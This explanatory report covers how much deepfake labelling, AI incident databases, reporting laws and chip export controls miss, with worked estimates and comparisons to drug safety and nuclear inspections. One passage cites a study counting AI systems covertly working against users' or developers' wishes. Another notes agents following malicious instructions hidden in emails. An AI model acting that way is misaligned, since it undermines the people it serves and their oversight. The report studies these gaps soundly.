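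The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how many deepfakes arrive unmarked. If platforms apply labels only when they find a signal, and find 61% of the signals present, then about 54% of these deepfakes arrived with a signal (0.33 / 0.61) and 46% without. Both assumptions are shaky, because platforms may also use visual detectors and the people who posted the deepfakes may have favoured different tools. The study also counted convincing fakes made with ordinary editing software or video game footage, which would never have had an AI mark. The experts could count only the fakes they recognised, so the most convincing ones may be missing from the sample behind the 33% figure.

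The figure is much lower in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports an analysis by Resemble AI, which sells detection software, of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI media, which implies about 37,000 files in total. The number of AI-made files depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine files, about 1,800 of the 3,379 flags would be wrong. Even then, the brands would have disclosed AI use in only two of roughly 1,600 AI-made files. A missing disclosure in these ads is therefore little evidence that a file is free of AI media. The figure doesn't measure how many brands broke a rule, because they may not have had to disclose AI use in every case.

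### Does a missing credential mean anything?

In its explainer, C2PA begins its answer to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" with "Maybe". It adds that credentials are optional and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has one. The group does not want a "two-tier media ecosystem" in which people trust files less because they lack a credential. Under this open-world reading, a credential can support a claim about where a file came from, but the absence of one proves nothing. The audits support this reading, since so many files had lost their signals or never had any.

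But viewers rarely see the credential or the explainer. They see a feed where only some pictures have an AI label, and some experiments found that such labels make people trust the unlabelled pictures slightly more. Platform rules add to the problem. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that say they label AI content automatically from signals in the file. It also quotes a Meta help page that says users do not have to label AI images, though Meta will label those its systems detect. An AI image that has lost its signal can therefore appear on Instagram without a label and without its poster breaking that rule. C2PA's advice is sound, but labelling only some AI pictures encourages people to ignore it.

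According to *Dream machine* (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media" instead of trying to get AI content disclosed. Cameras would sign genuine photographs, and viewers would look for the signature. The list would then contain vouched-for pictures instead of suspect ones, so a deceiver would gain nothing by removing a mark. Honest people would be at a disadvantage if they had older cameras or their photographs lost their signatures during an upload. The change would also create the two tiers that C2PA wants to avoid. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, described the extreme version to The Washington Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people have to mistrust every picture until someone authenticates it.

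### Which labelling duties apply

Laws can make a missing label more informative by requiring one. As of early December 2026, the main duties in the EU and California are:

| Place | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark output in a form that software can detect | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
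| EU | Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes, or to publish text on matters of public interest | Label the content visibly | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Providers of generative AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |

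The later EU date comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave systems already on the market four extra months. That period ended on 2 December, and providers who do not mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Free and open-source systems are not exempt, according to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), although someone who runs one on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

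Rijsbosch and colleagues list China with the EU and California among the places that legally require marking and disclosing AI content, and cite rules that China's internet regulator issued in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, adds that China requires labels on some advertisements.

Under EU rules, a deepfake can still be posted lawfully without a label. A person who makes one for purely personal purposes does not have to label it. The generator's provider must mark the file, but the mark may not survive the upload. Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and mentions labels as one optional way to do so. A viewer in the EU therefore cannot assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine or, if it is fake, that somebody has broken the law.

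The AI Act also doesn't provide for an independent check of whether the marks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the Act's marking rule requires no shared test, no outside audit and no detector outside the vendors' control. For now, most checks of whether the marks reach the viewer come from journalists and academics who plant files.

California's rule for platforms deals more directly with undisclosed gaps in provenance data. *AB 2713* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 30 September, requires platforms to tell users whether a file has any provenance data. Where a picture now has no label, users should be able to find out that it came with no record. In the headline experiment with "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps, a similar change removed the extra trust in unstamped headlines. Such a notice may work less well in a feed where most pictures carry it and people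 stop reading it. The rule also covers only data that meets widely adopted standards, and it forbids platforms from removing that data only when they do so knowingly and could technically avoid it.

From January, investigators could test the rule by planting the same AI picture twice, once with its credential and once as a screenshot. The first copy should get an AI label, and the second should get a notice that it has no provenance data. Investigators could also add ordinary photographs, with and without camera credentials, to measure how often platforms label genuine pictures as AI-made, which a test with only AI files cannot detect.

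## Estimating what AI incident databases miss

To estimate how many incidents a database lacks, researchers have to study how incidents reach it or compare it with other lists. Investigators can test a labelling scheme by planting fake pictures, but testing an incident database that way would require causing real harm, such as a misdiagnosis or wrongful arrest.

### How incidents get into the databases

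Recent studies mostly draw on three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. The OECD monitor keeps a separate category for "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC also includes controversies about AI. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit an entry to AIAAIC, and reviewers check submissions before publishing them.

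The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article when they happen to read about an incident, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. An incident that none of them reads about will probably not be added to the database.

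The OECD monitor, which collects and sorts articles automatically, listed 9,218 incidents at the time, but it counts some more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a death and the resulting lawsuit two months later can become two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. A database can therefore list one incident several times and still lack most others.

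The choice of database strongly affects what a researcher finds. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These counts exclude duplicates, so the smaller databases may hold more of the incidents than the breakdown suggests.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor. The two hand-edited databases therefore held about 32% of the recorded incidents. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the language model used for merging was instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, which left some duplicates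 among the 6,129. But including the incidents that all three databases missed would lower the share.

Even when an incident is recorded, the entry may lack the details needed to explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases built from public information usually leave out an AI agent's activity logs and written reasoning. Without these, an outsider often cannot tell whether the agent misread an instruction or followed a malicious one hidden in an email.

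### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws could bring in incidents that never make the news. The main ones differ in whom they cover and how quickly they require a report:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
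| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them.

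As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of the reports filed under any of these laws. New York's reporting duty and the EU's duty for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and California has not yet published its first annual account. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists getting enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

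### How much six filters remove

Mengesha and colleagues' six filters give a way to think about the size of the gap, although nobody has measured how many incidents pass each one. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur and 70% of those that reach each filter get through:

| Filter | An incident drops out when, for example, | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | nobody notices the harm | 700 |
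| Attribution | staff blame a tired radiologist | 490 |
| Recording | the hospital deletes the log | 343 |
| Disclosure | a settlement keeps the case confidential | 240 |
| Capture | a local paper runs the story, but no contributor reads it | 168 |
| Scope | the editors decide that it does not fit their definition | 118 |

About 12% of the incidents reach the database, even though each filter stops fewer than one in three of those that reach it. Repairing a single filter would still leave most incidents out. For example, a law requiring everyone to publicly disclose every incident they had on record would raise the total from 118 to 168. A law that sent reports to a confidential government office would add nothing to a public database.

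Pass rates also vary with the kind of harm, and small differences compound. An incident with a 95% chance at each filter has a 74% chance of reaching the database. With a 40% chance at each, it has a 0.4% chance. Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three groups by how likely they expect them to be recorded:

| Chance of an entry | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, new and clearly caused by AI; a consumer product; an English-speaking victim with the means to be heard | A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral; a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates |
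| Moderate | On record somewhere, but hard to attribute or disclose | A bias case that goes to court; a failure that only an academic survey finds; a terrorism case that a government keeps quiet |
| Low | Slow and spread over many people; remote or marginalised victims; an unregulated field | The credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes |

This grouping is expert judgement, but one search outside the news supports part of it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems covertly working against their users' or developers' wishes, or showing related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They argued that journalists are unlikely to cover technical failures in which nobody dies, so they analysed more than 183,420 screenshots and shared chat logs posted on X instead of news articles. They found 698 incidents between October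 2025 and March 2026, nearly half as many as the AI Incident Database had recorded since it began. Many of the 698 were minor and might not meet that database's definition of an incident, so the comparison shows how much a different source can turn up but does not measure the database's coverage.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If 30% of the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish. *Capture-recapture* applies the same reasoning to lists.

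Suppose database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. A therefore holds 30% of B's incidents. If it also holds 30% of all incidents, the total is

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000.

Together the databases hold 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so 560 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that an incident in B is no more likely than any other to be in A. If the contributors to both databases read the same newspapers, this assumption fails. Suppose that 1,000 incidents really happened but newspapers covered only 500 of them. A picked up 60% of those 500 and B picked up 40%, independently of each other. The databases still hold 300 and 200 incidents, but now they share 120, and the formula gives

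300 × 200 / 120 = 500.

Suppose two AI incident databases hold 380 different incidents between them, and newspapers covered 500 of the 1,000 incidents that happened. A researcher who estimates the total from the overlap between the databases would get 500 and conclude that 120 incidents are missing, when 620 are. Both databases miss the incidents that newspapers didn't cover, so they overlap more than they would if each drew on all 1,000, which makes them look more complete than they are.

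Matching errors push the estimate up instead. If researchers recognise only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Duplicates and vague entries make such errors likely with AI incidents.

A third list helps most if it does not depend on the news, such as hospital fault logs or insurance claims. With three lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly pairs of them overlap for reasons other than chance. They must still make an assumption about the incidents missing from all three, which they cannot test with the data. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses overlapping reporting systems in this way to estimate the number of deadly incidents that no system recorded and the number of people who died in them.

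No published study appears to apply capture-recapture to AI incident databases. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), uses it to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from several incomplete logs. Theodoro checked the estimates against a separate ledger of the true number of actions and found them good under some conditions. But when simulated losses fell more heavily on actions that one of the logs could not record, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number as little as 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

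The merged data from Allmendinger and colleagues provide most of what is needed for a first estimate of the number of AI incidents, but not how many of the 2,872 incidents in the hand-edited databases are also in the OECD monitor. If the monitor includes half of them, the formula gives a total of about 15,000 incidents since 2016. If it includes a quarter, the total is about 27,000. Because all three databases rely mainly on news, either figure would be closer to the number of newsworthy incidents than to the number of all incidents.

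### How many drug side effects go unreported

Medicine has much better measurements of under-reporting. Doctors can report suspected side effects to a national scheme, and researchers can test how complete those reports are by comparing them with cases found through close monitoring of hospitals or general practices.

Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review is the standard source on the under-reporting of drug side effects. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, it covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, which means that in the typical study about six side effects in a hundred were reported. *An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) describes reporting by health professionals as still low.

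The evidence in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, is mixed on whether doctors report the worst reactions and leave out the mild ones. A Canadian study found 674 cases over six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin come away. The national scheme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Among 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, the figure was 47.5%.

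Coverage thus ranged from 4% to 72% for reactions that doctors could hardly overlook, which is a good reason not to apply the 94% figure to AI. AI incidents also differ from side effects in ways that could make them either less or more likely to be reported. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient took, but a rejected loan applicant may not know that an AI model was involved, so harms of that kind may be even less likely to reach a database. A chatbot's threatening message, unlike an ordinary rash, can attract reporters from several countries. The drug studies do show that most cases can go unrecorded even when members of a profession used to keeping records are required or invited to report them.

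### What happens when researchers build on the databases

Allmendinger and colleagues used their 9,001 incidents to test whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI systems cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in 18,229 company filings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether a company had warned of the relevant type before an incident or in its next regular filing after it.

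They could do this for 1,901 incidents. In half of them, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before nor afterwards. Disclosure was much better for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, than for harms to society at large, such as disinformation:

| Type of harm | Incidents | Share with the risk type disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 67% |
| Harms to society at large | 169 | 2% |
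| All types | 1,901 | 50% |

The overall figure of 50% depends on the mix of incidents in the databases. If they record only one in ten harms to society but every incident of other types, the true number of harms to society would be 1,690 rather than the recorded 169. At the same disclosure rates, companies would have failed to disclose the risk type in about 71% of cases. The contrast between 67% and 2% is more reliable because it compares rates within each type. It could still be wrong if, for example, the recorded system failures are the ones that companies were most likely to warn about.

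The matching also removed 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no SEC-registered company, so developers that were still private, such as OpenAI, are missing from the comparison. Misuse by malicious people makes up 43% of all recorded incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often name no company. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases rely on media coverage and that their results may understate how much companies leave out. Readers who see only the headline figure could easily assume it covers all AI harm.

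Company filings are also a poor way to fill the gaps in the databases. Of the 1,901 incidents, companies reported fewer than 2% in their filings.

### Reading a rising or falling count

The number of incidents a database records in a year depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × coverage.

If a database's yearly incident count doubles from 100 to 200, people may have used AI twice as much, each use may have become twice as dangerous, or the database may have recorded twice as large a share of incidents. A researcher can't tell which from the count alone. If the share recorded, or coverage, stays roughly constant, a researcher can measure the trend in incidents without knowing the exact coverage, because it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. But a new reporting law or a wave of media interest will change coverage.

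Drug side-effect data show how much changes in reporting can affect counts. In Ghana, reported side effects rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Better reporting is a much more likely explanation than medicines becoming ten times as harmful in six years. In the United States, reports of serious side effects grew four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions between 1998 and 2005. Greater use of drugs explains only part of that rise, and the rest could come from more dangerous drugs, more reporting or both.

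Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case of this kind for chatbots and self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers then used company data and surveys to estimate what had happened in US conversations about suicide or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
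| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Of those, conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of bad ones grew. Someone who looked only at the database might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had also measured bad responses in especially difficult conversations, so the share in ordinary ones may be lower. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen.

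Shaffer Shane and colleagues faced the same problem with the X posts they studied. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months, while posts discussing this kind of behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain much of the rest.

A falling incident rate needs the same care. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use, aiming for a measure like road deaths per mile driven. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on, for example, banned accounts and illegal content. The use index averages measures such as user numbers and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the use index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit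 of use fell by about 80%.

The fall could mean that AI became more reliable or that journalists lost interest in ordinary failures. The paper's researchers suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing. For under-reporting to explain the whole fall, coverage in 2025 would have to be about a fifth of what it was in 2023, for example 10% instead of 50%. That is a steep drop for two years, but a smaller one could still explain part of the fall.

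The researchers recalculated the ratio with one or two of the data sources left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that the result does not depend on any one source, but it cannot rule out a bias that several sources share, such as businesses' reluctance to admit failures. The remaining sources are also flawed, because a company that looks harder for misuse will ban more accounts even if misuse stays the same. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and its users' daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

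The paper calls its finding directional, not definitive, and says the true number of failures inside businesses is unknown. An insurer that based its prices on the 80% fall would charge too little if much of the fall came from incidents no longer making the news.

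## Tracing chips and data centres that nobody reported

The hardware that trains large models is harder to overlook than an AI failure, which may leave no trace except in the memories of the people it harmed. A few factories make the chips, shippers carry them across borders, and a building with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. Investigators can therefore use customs records, court cases and satellite images to look for unreported hardware.

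### What companies tell regulators

Rules on computing power, or *compute*, often set a threshold in operations (single additions or multiplications). Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. About 320 H100s would reach the threshold in a year at full speed, or about 800 at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

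The United States imposed a similar duty for 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

US officials also learn about AI chips abroad through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. For years these controls covered the hardware but not who was using it. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data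 centre without a US licence. The export records could be correct and complete under the rules but contain nothing about the Chinese user.

BIS (2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers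 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the seller has to report them.

| Source | What the regulator receives | What it learns only if a company finds out and says so |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | A developer's statement that a model has passed 10²⁵ operations | How much compute a training run really used |
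| US export filings | The quantity and recipient of each declared shipment | Whether the chips are still there |
| US licence applications for remote access | The customers that the applicant knows about | Who else is using the chips |
| US reports on exempt sales | Sales to US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | Any later resale or change of use |

Much of this depends on the word "knowledge", because an exporter that does not know who will rent the chips does not have to apply for a licence. The rule does try to prevent convenient ignorance by requiring exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including looking into who owns them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but the companies still do these checks themselves. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the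 Federal Register, likewise relies on the buyer to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

Export records do not show where chips are today. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS holds figures for cumulative shipments and that its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres in a pre-approval programme must keep such logs and report twice a year. At any other data centre, an inspector could count the chips but might have no list to check the count against.

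### A chip registry with random inspections

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to supply that list. Monitors at the chip factories would record every chip's serial number. Whoever held the chip on its way to the customer would be responsible for it, and a directory would list the final owner and be updated after each resale or loss. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. They would check the number on each chip, look for tampering, and read a log on the chip that shows whether it was used in a forbidden training run.

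Random sampling makes this affordable. If owners have diverted a share *d* of the registered chips, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

With *d* at 2% and *n* at 150, the chance of finding at least one diverted chip is 95%. In a large registry, this chance barely depends on the total number of chips, so 150 checks work as well for ten million chips as for a hundred thousand. If owners have diverted only one chip in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

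The same sample cannot include a chip that was never registered, because inspectors choose which chips to check from the registry. Suppose a country has 20,000 unregistered chips and 100,000 registered ones, of which owners have diverted 2,000. The 150 checks will probably find about three diverted chips. Checking every chip in the registry would find all 2,000, but that is only 9% of the 22,000 diverted or unregistered chips.

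Shavit proposes counting chips at the factory. If factories have made a million chips and owners have registered 950,000, officials know that 50,000 are missing from the registry, though not where they are. Few registries have such an independent total, but this one would cover only chips made after the count begins. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate. By 2026 the stock had grown to about 20 million, so a registry that started now would have to rely on owners to declare most existing chips.

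Finding a training run also takes many more checks than finding ordinary diversion, because the run may have used a tiny fraction of the world's chips. Shavit calculated that if there were ten million chips, inspectors would need to make about 77,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching each run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. Allowing for faster chips raises this to 232,000 checks a year, which would require about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the figure for ten million H100s would be 2.4 million checks.

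Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper version that doesn't require inspectors to travel. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Missing the deadline would lead to an investigation. They argue that these checks would disrupt data centres very little, since operators already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults.

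All these figures hold only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme included deceiving on-site inspectors. If inspectors recognise a diverted chip only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and raising the chance back to 95% takes about 300 checks.

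Signals from the chips themselves could also reveal their location. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach servers in known places. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks work only once someone has installed and connected the chip, so if there is no response, the chip may be in a warehouse or in the wrong country.

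### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Shavit modelled the scheme partly on nuclear inspections, which once had the same weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. Each declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it has gone missing.

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and accurately reported that the declared reactor fuel was where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not routinely enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council demanded that it give up any such programme and gave inspectors much wider access. Within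 months they uncovered the secret work.

Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to a heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of known facilities. The IAEA had tested whether the entries in Iraq's declaration were true, but had hardly tested whether any were missing. Its agreements allowed special inspections elsewhere if it had reason to suspect a site, but it had no such reason after finding nothing wrong with the declared material.

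In the early 1990s the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors should judge whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. For example, samples taken in North Korea in 1992 did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, which suggested that the declaration left some out. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information to compare. A country that accepts it has to report on uranium mines, nuclear research, factories for enrichment equipment and exports of specialised parts, even where no nuclear material is present. The IAEA can compare one country's reported exports with what another country says it has. Inspectors can also visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to check for particles left by enrichment.

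Readers can tell from the wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusions whether anyone looked for missing entries. If a country has the protocol, the agency may conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use, once it has completed a wider evaluation. If a country has only the older kind of agreement, the agency concludes that the *declared* material did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres against their building plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, and asking suppliers of specialised equipment whom they have sold to. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they gave more attention to monitoring known facilities than to finding unknown ones. Seven of the eight included a registry of chip locations.

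### How many chips have been smuggled

The US has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand, but admitted that little information was available (CNAS 2023). In June 2025, CNAS estimated the number for 2024 using a probabilistic model that extrapolated from known cases (CNAS 2025). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a total up to the end of 2025.

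| Estimate | Period | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands of chips | – |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | All years to 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 |

The rows don't measure how fast smuggling grew, because they cover different periods and use different units, and because investigators were looking much harder by 2026. Still, the later figures show that the guess for 2023 would have been a poor guide to 2024.

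Epoch AI found indictments and press investigations that pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about the same as the bottom of its range for the total. Those sources covered around 45% of the total if its median estimate is right, and 19% if the top of the range is right. Anyone who estimates the total from known cases has to assume such a percentage, because it can't be worked out from those cases alone. Known cases may also be unrepresentative, because prosecutors charge the smugglers whom investigators managed to trace. The 300,000 may also include some chips that were never smuggled, since an indictment is an accusation.

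Trade statistics can point to smuggled chips even when no smuggler is caught. When servers go from Malaysia to China, both customs services should record them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with chip smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs services often disagree about the origin, value or category of the same goods. It also covers only one route. If an H100-equivalent in a server costs about $40,000, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 of them, or 12% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

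Another approach is to estimate how much computing power China is using. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the workloads of China's AI industry and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague, who had not shared his result beforehand, counted legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign capacity and got 2.7 million. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about smuggling. Removing 660,000 smuggled chips would lower the second figure by about a quarter, and the workload count, which the author describes as partly guesswork, could easily be wrong by that much.

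Some of these gaps were disclosed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% and stated that this excluded smuggled chips, so readers could tell the figure was probably too low. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled chips in April 2026, according to its changelog. Including the median estimate would raise the share to between 8% and 9%.

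Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

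Senate testimony by Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, shows how little a manufacturer may know about where its products end up. Nvidia sells many chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres. One customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, which it denies. NPR reports that Huang learned of the US investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers during a visit. Huang said that Nvidia was learning from the news, like everyone else, about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed.

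Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang in private. By their count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). It is unclear from the count whether he lacked the information or was being cautious under questioning. Either would be a problem for an export rule that depends on what sellers know and are willing to say.

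The smuggling figures also leave out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese users over the internet. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Neither customs records nor a count of chips inside China would show this use.

### How large a data centre has to be before outsiders notice

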